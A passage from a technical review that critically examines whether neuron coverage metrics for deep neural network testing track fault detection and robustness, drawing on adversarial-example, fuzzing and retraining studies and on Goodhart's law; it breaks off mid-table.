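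Neuron coverage rose from 26.2% to 27.0% over all five steps. A metric that barely changes when familiar images are slightly altered isn't obviously worse than one that rises sharply when an attack runs longer than it needs to, though Ma and colleagues treated this kind of insensitivity as a weakness.

### Perturbed images that the network gets right

If perturbation alone can raise coverage, it should be possible to raise coverage without causing new mistakes. Yuan and colleagues tested this. They had already found that NBC, SNAC and the distance version of surprise coverage were higher for adversarial examples than for ordinary test images, and they suspected that the perturbations caused the difference, not the mistakes.

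They picked 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at random and perturbed them with the Carlini-Wagner method or PGD, without changing the network's answers. They compared these 1,000 images with the full, unaltered test set. They reasoned that a metric that reflected the power to reveal faults should score the small set above zero but below the full one, which had ten times as many images.

The surprise coverage figures below are numbers of sections reached, because Yuan and colleagues did not convert them into percentages. All the figures count only the coverage that the test images add to that of the training data.

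| Metric | Network | 10,000 ordinary images | 1,000 images, Carlini-Wagner | 1,000 images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC | ResNet-50 | 0% | 3.33% | 0% |
| NBC | VGG-16 | 0.27% | 2.06% | 0% |
| NBC | MobileNet-V2 | 0% | 1.12% | 0% |
| SNAC | ResNet-50 | 0% | 2.30% | 0% |
| SNAC | VGG-16 | 0.53% | 4.30% | 0% |
| SNAC | MobileNet-V2 | 0% | 1.70% | 0% |
| Surprise (distance) | ResNet-50 | 146 | 0 | 463 |
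| Surprise (distance) | VGG-16 | 253 | 52 | 1,295 |
| Surprise (distance) | MobileNet-V2 | 148 | 0 | 427 |

With Carlini-Wagner perturbations, NBC and SNAC were higher for the 1,000 images than for the full test set on all three networks. With PGD perturbations, the same was true of surprise coverage. Of the four metrics, only neural coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues designed, gave the expected order every time.

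For SNAC and NBC, this experiment avoids the problem of test set size. Removing images can't raise either metric, so the 1,000 unperturbed images can't have had higher coverage than the full set they came from. On ResNet-50, the full set's SNAC was zero, so theirs was too. Perturbing the images raised it to 2.3% without changing the network's predictions.

The PGD results are harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these metrics respond to how much an input differs from the training data, but the harmless PGD images didn't raise NBC or SNAC at all. With successful PGD attacks on the test images, SNAC had been 13.0%, 14.9% and 3.1% on the same three networks. Perhaps a PGD perturbation too weak to change the network's answer is also too weak to push any neuron past its limit. If so, mistakes and extreme activations may occur together for PGD, and the evidence against SNAC comes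 mainly from the Carlini-Wagner images.

Another of their experiments compared two test sets of the same size, one with 10,000 different test images and the other with 10,000 noisy copies of 100 test images, made by adding random noise. Since the training data had already reached many of KMNC's sections, they counted how many more each test set reached. With k = 100 on ResNet-50, the different images added 8.5 percentage points to KMNC, while the noisy copies added 27.0. On VGG-16 the figures were 7.5 and 45.3, and on MobileNet-V2 they were 4.8 and 10.0. The networks may have misclassified some of the noisy copies, so we can conclude little about failures from these results. But anyone can evidently raise KMNC without collecting new images.

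### Are harmless perturbations useful anyway?

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) replied in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, the critique of NLC that also questioned how its inventors ranked test sets. They first object that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a crash can have much lower coverage than a large set of tests that all pass. A better coverage metric therefore doesn't always have to give a higher score to the set that reveals more faults.

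This is right, but it weakens the original argument for the metrics. If a set full of failures doesn't necessarily have high coverage, a rise in coverage after adding failures is no evidence that the metric works.

Kim and colleagues also object that a metric may be right to reward perturbed images, because they argue that these images are useful for finding errors that appear when developers retrain a network on new data. An adversarial perturbation moves an image towards the network's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from those that get another, even if the image doesn't cross it. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat 95% for "cat", and a perturbation lowers this to 55%. The answer is still correct, but a small change in the network could now make it wrong.

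To test the idea, they used DeepCrime, a tool that imitates developers' mistakes, to make 101 faulty networks for CIFAR-10. The original test set exposed 44 of them, and a harmlessly perturbed version of the set exposed 46.

A difference of two networks is too small to show that perturbation helps. At best, the perturbed set exposed the same 44 networks as the other set, plus two more. If either set was equally likely to be the one that exposed each of those two, the same set would expose both half of the time by chance. If the sets disagreed about more than two networks, the evidence is even weaker.

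A bigger difficulty is that Kim and colleagues perturbed the whole test set, while Yuan and colleagues perturbed only 1,000 of its 10,000 images. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that harmless perturbations don't make a test set much worse. It doesn't show that a perturbed tenth of the set is as good as the whole set, which is what the NBC and SNAC scores for the Carlini-Wagner images implied. A more direct test would compare 1,000 perturbed images with the same images unperturbed and with the full set, using many more damaged networks.

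Even if images near the boundary are valuable, these metrics may not measure that value. PGD also moves images towards the boundary, but NBC and SNAC were zero for the harmless PGD images. Surprise coverage showed the opposite pattern: it rose far above its level on the full test set with PGD and fell to zero on two networks with Carlini-Wagner. A tester who wants images near the boundary could find them more directly by using the network's confidence.

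When coverage rises after someone adds inputs to a test set, we can be certain only that some activations reached values the earlier inputs didn't produce. To link the rise to failures, a researcher would have to add equal numbers of new ordinary inputs, harmlessly perturbed inputs and adversarial examples to separate copies of the test set, with perturbations of similar strength in the last two. Only the extra rise from the adversarial examples could count as a response to mistakes. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared harmless and adversarial inputs for language models and found that the adversarial texts added only about 0.3% more coverage.

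## What happens when test inputs are optimised for coverage?

Adding images to a test set raises coverage as a side effect, but a tester can also raise it deliberately by altering each image to activate more neurons. According to claim C, pursuing coverage this way finds failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this claim in 2020 by adding a coverage goal to two standard attacks, Carlini-Wagner and PGD, and checking whether the resulting test sets were better.

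### An attack with a coverage term

The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack has two terms, one for fooling the network and one for keeping the change small. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a third, so that the attack minimises

α × L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖ + λ × Σₗ D(aₗ(x + δ), U).

- x is the original image, y is its correct class, and δ is the change to its pixels.
- L is a penalty that shrinks as the answer of the network h moves away from y, and α sets its weight.
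- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, here the largest change to any single pixel.
- aₗ(x + δ) stands for the activations in layer l on the altered image, and U is the uniform distribution, in which every neuron has an equal share of the layer's activity.
- D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the activations are from equal shares, and λ sets the weight of this goal.

PGD maximises the network's error instead of minimising a penalty, so there the new term has to count against the total.

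To calculate D for a layer of n neurons, we divide each activation by the layer's total to get shares p₁ to pₙ, then sum pᵢ × ln(n × pᵢ) over all n neurons. The table shows D for an invented layer of four neurons, alongside neuron coverage (NC) at t = 0.2 after the usual layer rescaling.

| Activations | Divergence D | NC, t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.31 | 25% |
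| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 0.07 | 75% |

Lower divergence usually comes with higher coverage, but not always. D falls by more than three quarters from the first row to the second, while NC stays the same. If all four activations were 2, D would reach its minimum of zero, but NC would be undefined because layer rescaling would divide zero by zero.

The attack optimises a stand-in for NC. Harel-Canada and colleagues explain in a 2019 thesis version of the work that one calculation of NC took between 1 and 94 seconds, depending on the network, and an attack needs thousands of steps. NC would also be a poor target for gradient-based optimisation, because it changes only when a neuron crosses the threshold.

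### Coverage rose and attack success fell

The experiment produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, with every class equally represented before the attack. It used eight networks: four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers with more than 500,000 neurons each, and two networks that steer a car. Harel-Canada and colleagues set λ to 0 or to a power of ten from 1 to 100,000. They applied the term to one layer at a time, trying every layer in the digit classifiers and about six evenly spaced layers in the larger networks. They also varied how far PGD could change a pixel and how much confidence in a wrong answer the Carlini-Wagner attack was set to produce.

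At t = 0.2, the method raised NC by an average of 17% relative to the unaltered images. The largest rise was 99%, in FCNet10, a ten-layer digit classifier whose coverage went from 16.8% to about 33%. Some of the average rise may come from the attacks themselves, but probably not much, since Ma and colleagues found that ordinary attacks hardly change NC. The method was less reliable at high thresholds. At t = 0.75, NC fell by an average of 16% in one of the steering networks.

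The cost was a lower attack success rate, which fell at every increase in λ.

| Weight on coverage (λ) | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

The loss was not inevitable for every test set. In about 23% of them, the attack succeeded on every image.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also calculated the correlation between NC and attack success for each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7 in either direction. Only two were strong and positive, both for FCNet10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The next table gives the results at t = 0.2, along with the rises in coverage. DAVE2-N is the steering network that Pei and colleagues called DAVE-norminit.

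| Network | NC before | Average relative rise | Largest relative rise | Correlation, Carlini-Wagner | Correlation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | 61.2% | 22.6% | 61.7% | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| FCNet10 | 16.8% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Conv1DNet | 12.7% | 8.8% | 45.3% | none | −0.37 |
| Conv2DNet | 23.9% | 9.1% | 36.5% | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| ResNet56 | 26.9% | 4.3% | 11.8% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
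| DenseNet121 | 12.9% | 7.0% | 14.5% | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| DAVE2 | 13.3% | 4.4% | 30.6% | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| DAVE2-N | 14.7% | 26.8% | 59.3% | none | −0.10 |

Two networks have no correlation for Carlini-Wagner, most likely because the attack success rate never varied.

Of the 64 results, 33 were negative, and Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded that raising NC is likely to harm defect detection. The correlations alone don't support this, because they show no consistent relationship in either direction. Only one of the 33 negative correlations was strong (−0.83, for DenseNet121 at t = 0), and ResNet56 had moderate positive correlations under both attacks.

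The correlations also mix the effects of several settings. Letting PGD make larger pixel changes makes the attack succeed more often and may also push more neurons over the threshold. This could produce a positive correlation even in a network where a higher λ reduces attack success. The averages for each value of λ are better evidence because they show what happened when the weight on coverage increased.

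### Less natural images

A test image is of little use if nobody can tell what the right answer is. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore measured how natural the altered images looked, using two scores designed for image generators. Both scores rely on InceptionV3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

The Inception Score is high when InceptionV3 confidently assigns each image to a single class and the set as a whole contains many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, here the altered images and the originals. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features that InceptionV3 extracts from each set, then measures how far apart the two distributions are. With a single feature, FID would be

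(difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)².

A lower FID means the altered images are more natural. If the feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the originals, and a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 in the altered images, FID would be (8 − 5)² + (3 − 2)² = 10.

The study left out the digit classifiers here because the scores were designed for photographs. There were again 64 correlations, 32 for each score. In 44 of them, higher coverage went with less natural images. Ten of these were strong, including one of 0.97 between NC and FID for DAVE2. Only one strong correlation linked higher coverage with more natural images, for the Inception Score on DenseNet121.

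This is stronger evidence of harm than the correlations with attack success, though the paper's claim that raising NC "invariably" raises FID is too strong. Eight of the 32 correlations with FID had the opposite sign, but all eight were weak or close to it. Each FID also came from only 100 images, which is few for estimating how thousands of features vary together.

The distortion depends partly on the attack. PGD limits the size of the change, so raising λ can't make the picture much worse, and more than half of PGD's results for naturalness were not statistically significant. With a large λ, the Carlini-Wagner attack can change the picture much more to make activations more even.

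Other test generators have a similar problem. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) used models of what the data normally look like to separate valid from invalid test inputs. Across eight networks, three test generators and four coverage metrics, the invalid inputs had higher coverage than the valid ones 25% of the time, lower coverage 28% of the time and equal coverage the other 47%. Neither kind consistently had higher coverage, so a search guided only by coverage would not systematically avoid invalid inputs.

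Harel-Canada and colleagues found extreme examples when they ran DeepXplore and DeepTest, a 2018 tool that transforms driving scenes and also uses NC as its guide. Many of the resulting pictures were completely white but kept the original scene's steering angle as their label. No driver could choose an angle from a blank picture, so we learn nothing about the network from a "wrong" answer on one.

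DeepXplore's rule that it may only lighten or darken the whole picture helps explain the white images. Pei and colleagues used a step size of 10 for the driving networks, with pixel values from 0 to 255, so 26 brightening steps would turn even a black pixel white. The search for disagreements could cause this even without the coverage term. The white images are therefore better evidence of weak rules for realism than of a fault in NC.

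### Turning digits into eights

The third test was whether the network's answers were still spread across the classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues argued that a good test set should produce varied outputs, and measured this with Pielou's evenness, a score that ecologists use for the balance between species:

evenness = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ ÷ ln C,

where pₖ is the share of answers in class k and C is the number of classes. If the answers are spread equally over ten digits, evenness is 1. If half are 3s and half are 8s, it is ln 2 ÷ ln 10, or 0.30. If all of them are 8s, it is 0.

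Only three of the 64 correlations between NC and evenness were strong and positive. But 39 were above zero and 21 were not, so as a group they don't show that coverage makes the answers less even.

Evenness is also closely tied to attack success. Each test set began with equal numbers from every class, so if every attack fails and the network classifies everything correctly, evenness stays at 1, a perfect score. For FCNet10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, NC's correlations with attack success were −0.67, 0.76 and 0.75 at thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, while its correlations with evenness were 0.77, −0.70 and −0.76. The two sets of correlations are opposite in sign and nearly equal in size, so they shouldn't count as separate findings.

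In a more informative experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues examined which classes the model's predictions moved to. They took 100 images of each digit, measured each digit's NC at ten thresholds, and ranked the digits by NC. The 8s tended to activate the most neurons, with an average rank of 2.1, and the 6s the fewest, with an average rank of 8.6.

They then took 300 digits that Conv2DNet classified correctly, 30 from each class, and ran an attack with the coverage term. NC at t = 0.2 rose by about 40%, to 34%. The share of images that the network classified as 8 rose from 10% to 45%, while 6, 1 and 9, which initially had the lowest coverage, were among the least common predictions. Adding features of an 8 to other digits was apparently the easiest way to activate more neurons.

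The plain attack might also have produced many 8s, so we would need its figures to tell how many the coverage term caused. However, Harel-Canada and colleagues report that evenness fell as they increased the weight on coverage. Either way, a test set can reach higher coverage while its failures become more alike, and a developer who saw only the coverage figure would think the tests had become more varied.

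### One picture for two neurons

Suppose a driving network has one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single picture with both a car and a stop sign activates both neurons, so this one test is enough for 100% NC. It leaves three combinations untested: a car without a sign, a sign without a car, and neither. A network that brakes for stop signs only when there is also a car ahead would pass the test, but it would drive through every stop sign on an empty road.

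Two separate pictures, one of a car and one of a sign, would expose this fault but would miss a fault that appears only when a car and a sign occur together. Neuron coverage (NC) is 100% either way because it ignores combinations, as in DeepXplore's example of the red-nosed clown.

A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible combinations of neurons being on or off. Even FCNet5, with 478 neurons, has more than 10¹⁴³, so no test set could try them all. This is a reason not to treat high NC as a sign that little remains to be tested, though it doesn't mean that every combination should be tested.

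The example also assumes that each neuron detects one thing, as DeepXplore argued. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite earlier research that visualised what neurons respond to and found one that reacted to cats, foxes and cars. A photograph of a cat would cover that neuron without testing how the network handles cars.

### How much of the loss comes from having a second goal?

An optimiser with two goals will usually do worse on the first than an optimiser with only that goal. Let A be the ordinary attack's objective and B any other goal, such as making the picture greener. If a change δ₀ gives the lowest possible value of A, the change that minimises A + λB can't give a lower one.

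For example, suppose one change to an image has an attack objective of 2 and a divergence of 0.5, while another has an attack objective of 3 and a divergence of 0.1. With λ = 1, the totals are 2.5 and 3.1, so the optimiser picks the first change. With λ = 10, the totals are 7 and 4, so it picks the second, even though that change is the worse attack.

We should still expect attack success to fall as λ rises to 100,000, even though real optimisers don't find exact minima and the attack objective includes the size of the change as well as whether it fools the network. Part of the drop from 65% to 35% would probably have happened with a second goal unrelated to coverage. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers could run the same attacks with an irrelevant second goal of similar strength. Only a larger drop with the coverage term would be evidence against coverage. They could also make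 coverage the only goal, so that any mistakes by the network would be by-products of increasing coverage.

The same explanation fits the DeepXplore runs that found fewer disagreements with the coverage term switched on. Pei and colleagues expected this trade-off and told users that raising λ₂ puts more emphasis on covering neurons, while lowering it finds more disagreements.

Their argument that the remaining failures are more varied could still be right. Yang and colleagues found that coverage-driven methods produced fewer failures than gradient-based attacks, but different ones, even when both changed images in the same ways. Retraining networks on the gradient-based examples didn't protect them against the coverage-driven ones. But the two kinds of method also search differently, so the difference may not come from coverage.

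For a tester who only wants to find as many failures as possible, the reason for the drop makes little difference, because the plain attack found more of them and adding the coverage term was wasted effort. But the experiment tested only one way of raising NC, by spreading activations evenly in altered images, so it doesn't show that high coverage makes a test set bad. Raising NC by collecting more varied photographs might give a different result.

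Harel-Canada and colleagues became more careful in their claims about NC. The 2019 thesis concluded that NC "is not a meaningful measure for testing neural networks". In the 2020 paper, they write "We do not claim that NC is useless", describe their result as a lack of correlation, and warn against using NC as the objective when generating tests.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

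They model the law as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the real goal and ξ is the difference between them. For coverage, M could be NC, G the quality of the tests, and ξ everything else that raises NC, such as noise or the features of an 8. Among ordinary test sets, ξ may be small, which would make M a fair guide to G. But selecting or building test sets for a high M also favours those with a high ξ.

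In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) reserve the term "Goodhart's law" for cases where optimising a measure makes its relationship with the goal collapse. An imperfect correlation isn't enough to show this, because the measure may have been a poor guide from the start. We also need to know how the measure related to the goal before anybody optimised it.

Chen and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between coverage and failures in test sets that were not optimised for coverage, so optimisation had little correlation to remove. The weak correlations in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study are consistent with this.

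Variety is a better example of the law. In Yan and colleagues' test sets, NC rose with the number of groups of classes. In the digit experiment, optimisation raised NC while the network's answers became concentrated on the digit 8. The comparison isn't exact, because the first result concerns the classes of the images and the second concerns the network's answers. But we would expect both results if different classes activate different neurons and an optimiser finds an easier way to activate them.

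Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which the relationship between a measure and a goal can fail, and two of them fit coverage particularly well. In the extremal kind, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the search moves from photographs to noisy or blank pictures. One form of the causal kind is metric manipulation, where somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal, for example by scaling a network's neurons to raise NC without changing its answers. The other two are the regressional kind, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise, and the adversarial kind, in which somebody with different aims exploits the measure, as a supplier who had to meet a coverage target could do.

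The effect of optimisation also depends on how often the error is extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and the strong form becomes possible.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the correlation between measure and goal vanishes among the highest scores, yet the goal keeps improving. Suppose the measure is the sum of the goal and an independent error, both normally distributed, and the goal's variance is four times the error's. The goal then makes up four fifths of the measure on average, at any score. The correlation is still close to zero among the very highest scores, because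 the measure hardly varies there and the error obscures the effect of the remaining variation.

A near-zero correlation among heavily optimised test sets therefore doesn't prove that optimising was pointless. We also have to check whether the goal itself improved. For attack success it didn't, since the average fell at every step. (These theorems mostly concern measures that can rise without limit, while NC stops at 100%, so they apply to coverage only by analogy.)

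In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues directly compared using coverage as a target with using it as a check in ordinary software. They planted faults in four avionics systems, a NASA docking system and two parts of a medical infusion pump, then compared test sets of equal size. In the avionics systems, tests that a tool generated to satisfy three common coverage criteria found up to 40.6% fewer faults than random tests. In the other three systems, the generated tests matched or beat the random ones but often missed more than half of the faults.

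They also started from a large pool of random tests and kept only enough to preserve its coverage. For most combinations of system and criterion, these sets sometimes found more faults than purely random sets of the same size, by up to 13.1%. Both experiments used the same coverage criteria, but the second used random tests rather than tests built to satisfy them.

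## Does training or retraining for coverage make a network more robust?

According to claim C, pursuing coverage can repair failures as well as find them. Developers can retrain a network on images that raise its coverage, or make coverage one of the goals of training. In both cases the network usually also sees extra or altered images, which may improve it regardless of their effect on coverage. A fair test therefore compares it with a second network trained on equally varied data without the coverage goal.

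### Adding images that raise coverage

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) tested both halves of claim C in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, using eight image classifiers: three LeNets for MNIST, two networks for CIFAR-10 and three for SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. This is a different team from the Yan and colleagues who built test sets with more and fewer classes.

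They generated a large pool of adversarial examples. For each coverage metric, they picked the 250 examples that raised coverage most and added them to the training data. They did this ten times, so the last training set had 2,500 extra images. They then trained a network on each set. If claim C were true, each network should be harder to fool than the one before. For LeNet-1, all the coverage metrics rose as the training set grew, but none of the 11 measures of robustness improved steadily.

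Across all the networks, Kendall's τ between each of 12 coverage measures and each of 11 robustness measures was between −0.4 and 0.4. For the attack success rate, the correlations ranged from −0.2 to 0.2, and nine of the 12 were positive, meaning attacks succeeded slightly more often at higher coverage. Most of the other robustness measures describe the adversarial examples, such as how natural they look or whether they still fool the network after blurring, so those measures matter less here.

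The design favored claim C, because each step added adversarial examples as well as coverage, and training on adversarial examples usually helps. But 2,500 images are only 4% of the enlarged MNIST training set, which may be too few to make a visible difference. Yan and colleagues also didn't try adding randomly picked adversarial examples, so this experiment can't show whether picking them by coverage was better or worse.

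### Coverage-guided and gradient-based examples

Their next experiments compared PGD with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer. DeepHunter repeatedly alters images and uses coverage to decide which results to keep and alter further. It can change an image's brightness, contrast or blur, add noise, or shift, scale, shear or rotate the image.

Each method produced 1,000 images per network. On seven of the eight networks, PGD succeeded at least 99.8% of the time, while DeepHunter succeeded between 61.7% and 94.4%. On VGG-16, DeepHunter succeeded more often than PGD (94.4% against 88.7%).

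Yan and colleagues also report that PGD's largest pixel changes were 3 to 100 times smaller than DeepHunter's. The 100-fold figure is doubtful. It comes from CIFAR-10, where the average change was 3.2 for DeepHunter and 0.031 for PGD. No pixel can change by 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two averages may use different scales. The measure is also unfavorable to DeepHunter, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, because shifting a picture sideways can change many pixel values a lot without changing what it shows.

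They then altered the gradient-based attack to limit changes in coverage during the search. It still succeeded almost every time on every network, so an attacker doesn't need to raise coverage to find failures.

To test whether retraining could repair the networks, they retrained one copy of each on coverage-guided examples and another with PGD-based adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of three of the networks after retraining, with the change from the original network in brackets.

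| Network | Retraining | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Coverage-guided | 98.7% (−0.3) | 91.0% (+1.1) | 0% (0) |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | PGD | 97.0% (−2.0) | 90.1% (+0.2) | 30.5% (+30.3) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
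| First SVHN network | Coverage-guided | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
| First SVHN network | PGD | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |

Coverage-guided retraining reduced VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary images to 10%, the same as guessing. It raised the other seven networks' accuracy on coverage-guided images by 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points, but their accuracy under PGD attack stayed at or below 1.1%. PGD training protected much better against PGD. On coverage-guided images, it slightly raised the accuracy of the three LeNets and lowered that of the other five networks.

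Each kind of retraining thus worked best against its own kind of image. This is weak evidence about coverage, because the two procedures also differed in how they supplied examples. Adversarial training makes new adversarial examples against the current network at every step, whereas the coverage-guided examples were a fixed batch, mixed into the training data once. A fixed batch of PGD examples might also have given little protection against new PGD attacks, but Yan and colleagues didn't test this.

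### The replication

Yang and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2022 and added a larger network (ResNet-56), a dataset of higher-resolution satellite images (EuroSAT) and another gradient-based attack (FGSM). They confirmed that the coverage-driven method was worse than gradient-based methods at finding failures and at improving robustness.

Adversarial training doesn't repair the failures that coverage-guided testing finds. Yan and colleagues thought this was because PGD and coverage-guided testing alter images in different ways. PGD never rotates a picture, for example. But the failures still went unrepaired when Yang and colleagues had both methods alter images in the same ways, so this can't be the whole explanation.

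Yang and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of coverage. They retrained networks on generated images that had raised coverage and, separately, on generated images that had not. Retraining worked no better with the images that had raised coverage. If claim C were true, it should have worked better, because those images supposedly exercise parts of the network that the others miss.

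In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues also concluded that neuron coverage is a poor indicator of robustness, and they proposed tests that target robustness directly.

### Retraining a person detector

Those experiments all used networks that classify small images. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, used YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around people in photographs of crowds. They trained it on 10,000 photographs and set aside another 5,000 for finding failures.

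They altered these extra photographs either naturally, by changing the colours, sharpness, position or size, or with an adversarial attack that makes the detector draw huge numbers of false boxes. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false boxes. An altered photograph counted as a failure if the detector's score on it was 60% or less of its score on the original (30% or less in a stricter version). In some runs the altered photograph also had to have higher coverage than the original, measured by NC, NBC, SNAC or a combination of NBC and SNAC. They then added the failures to the training data and retrained the detector.

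The figures below are average improvements relative to the original detector.

| Alterations used in retraining | Tested on | With coverage condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Ordinary photographs | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural | Adversarial photographs | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Natural | Corrupted photographs | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary photographs | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial photographs | 63.5% | 67.2% |
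| Adversarial | Corrupted photographs | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Retraining on adversarial alterations raised the detector's score on adversarial photographs from 28.7% to an average of about 48%. Adding the coverage condition did not improve the result, with an average of about 47%.

The detector improved slightly more without coverage in five of the six rows, but we shouldn't conclude from this that coverage did harm. Each kind of alteration had only two runs without coverage, and results varied widely between runs. For example, the two runs for natural alterations improved the adversarial score by 58.3% and 68.6%.

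Much of the improvement may have come from the extra photographs rather than from the failures. Pavlitskaya and colleagues added each original photograph to the training data along with its altered copy, so the retrained detectors had seen many photographs of crowds that the first detector hadn't. This would explain why they also did 26% better on ordinary photographs, and why retraining on natural alterations protected them almost as well against the adversarial attack as retraining on adversarial ones. Retraining on the extra photographs without any alterations would have shown how much of the improvement came from new data.

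### A large retraining gain in 2026

The newest retraining study, *FuzzInsight*, reports a much bigger effect. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) ran a fuzzer based on DeepHunter on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They guided it with seven coverage metrics in turn and altered the images with fog, rain, blur and lighting changes. After retraining on the failures, the networks' average accuracy on other fuzzed images rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, while their average accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.4 points.

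The 2.8% is a misleading baseline. The fuzzer collected these images because the original network misclassified them, so that network was bound to score close to zero on them. Even a second network trained on the same data in the same way would probably score higher, because it wouldn't make all the same mistakes.

The test images were also not very different from the images used for retraining. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on failures found with one metric and tested it on failures found with others, but every search started from the same pictures. On CIFAR-100, 7,400 starting pictures led to about 923,000 failures, or roughly 125 per picture, so many test images must have been made from the same pictures as the retraining images, with different alterations. The starting pictures also came from the original test set, which makes the stable accuracy on that set less impressive.

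The retrained networks probably did learn to cope with fog and blur. But all of the setups used some coverage metric, so we can't compare the gain with that from altering pictures at random. The indirect evidence suggests that coverage contributed little:

- The choice among the seven metrics made almost no difference to the gain.
- The choice of starting pictures made a large one. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 84 points when the fuzzer spread its effort over nearly all the pictures, but 24 points when it kept returning to a few.
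- Guiding the fuzzer by NC didn't produce especially high NC. On all four datasets, the search guided by NC ended with the lowest or second-lowest NC of the seven.

Vekariya and colleagues themselves recommend choosing a metric that is cheap to compute and concentrating on varied starting pictures.

### Making coverage part of the training goal

Retraining on selected images affects coverage only indirectly. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, instead trained networks for coverage directly. NC and KMNC change in jumps, which makes them poor targets for training, so Piat and colleagues defined the coverage of a neuron as

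Cov = −KL(U, a),

where a is the distribution of the neuron's activations over a batch of images, before ReLU, and U is the uniform distribution over the neuron's range. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Harel-Canada and colleagues had used the same kind of divergence to even out the activations of different neurons on one image. Here it evens out the activations of one neuron over many images.

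If we cut the range into k equal sections and call the share of activations in section j pⱼ, the formula becomes approximately

Cov ≈ (ln(k × p₁) + ln(k × p₂) + … + ln(k × pₖ)) ÷ k.

Cov is 0, its maximum, when each of four sections has a quarter of the activations. It is −0.17 when the shares are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, and −0.43 when they are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. KMNC would be 100% in all three cases, because every section has some activations. An empty section would make Cov infinitely negative, so Piat and colleagues replace each activation with a small bell curve, which spreads a little of it over the whole range. This also makes the formula smooth enough for training.

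The network's coverage is the average over its neurons. Training then minimises

(the sum of the network's errors on the images) − ν × (the network's coverage),

with ν = 100 in the published results.

Training toward this goal could raise coverage partly by scaling neurons' activations, which does nothing for robustness. Piat and colleagues set each neuron's range just after randomly initializing the network's weights and kept it fixed. Suppose a neuron's range runs from −1 to 1 but its activations are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. In a ReLU network, scaling the neuron by 10 would make them cover the whole range without changing the network's answers.

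The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of trained network under several attacks. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes. "Coverage only" means perturbations chosen to maximise coverage regardless of the network's output, and "adversarial" means training on PGD examples.

| Images | Training | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Coverage only | PGD plus coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
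| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| SVHN | Coverage | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
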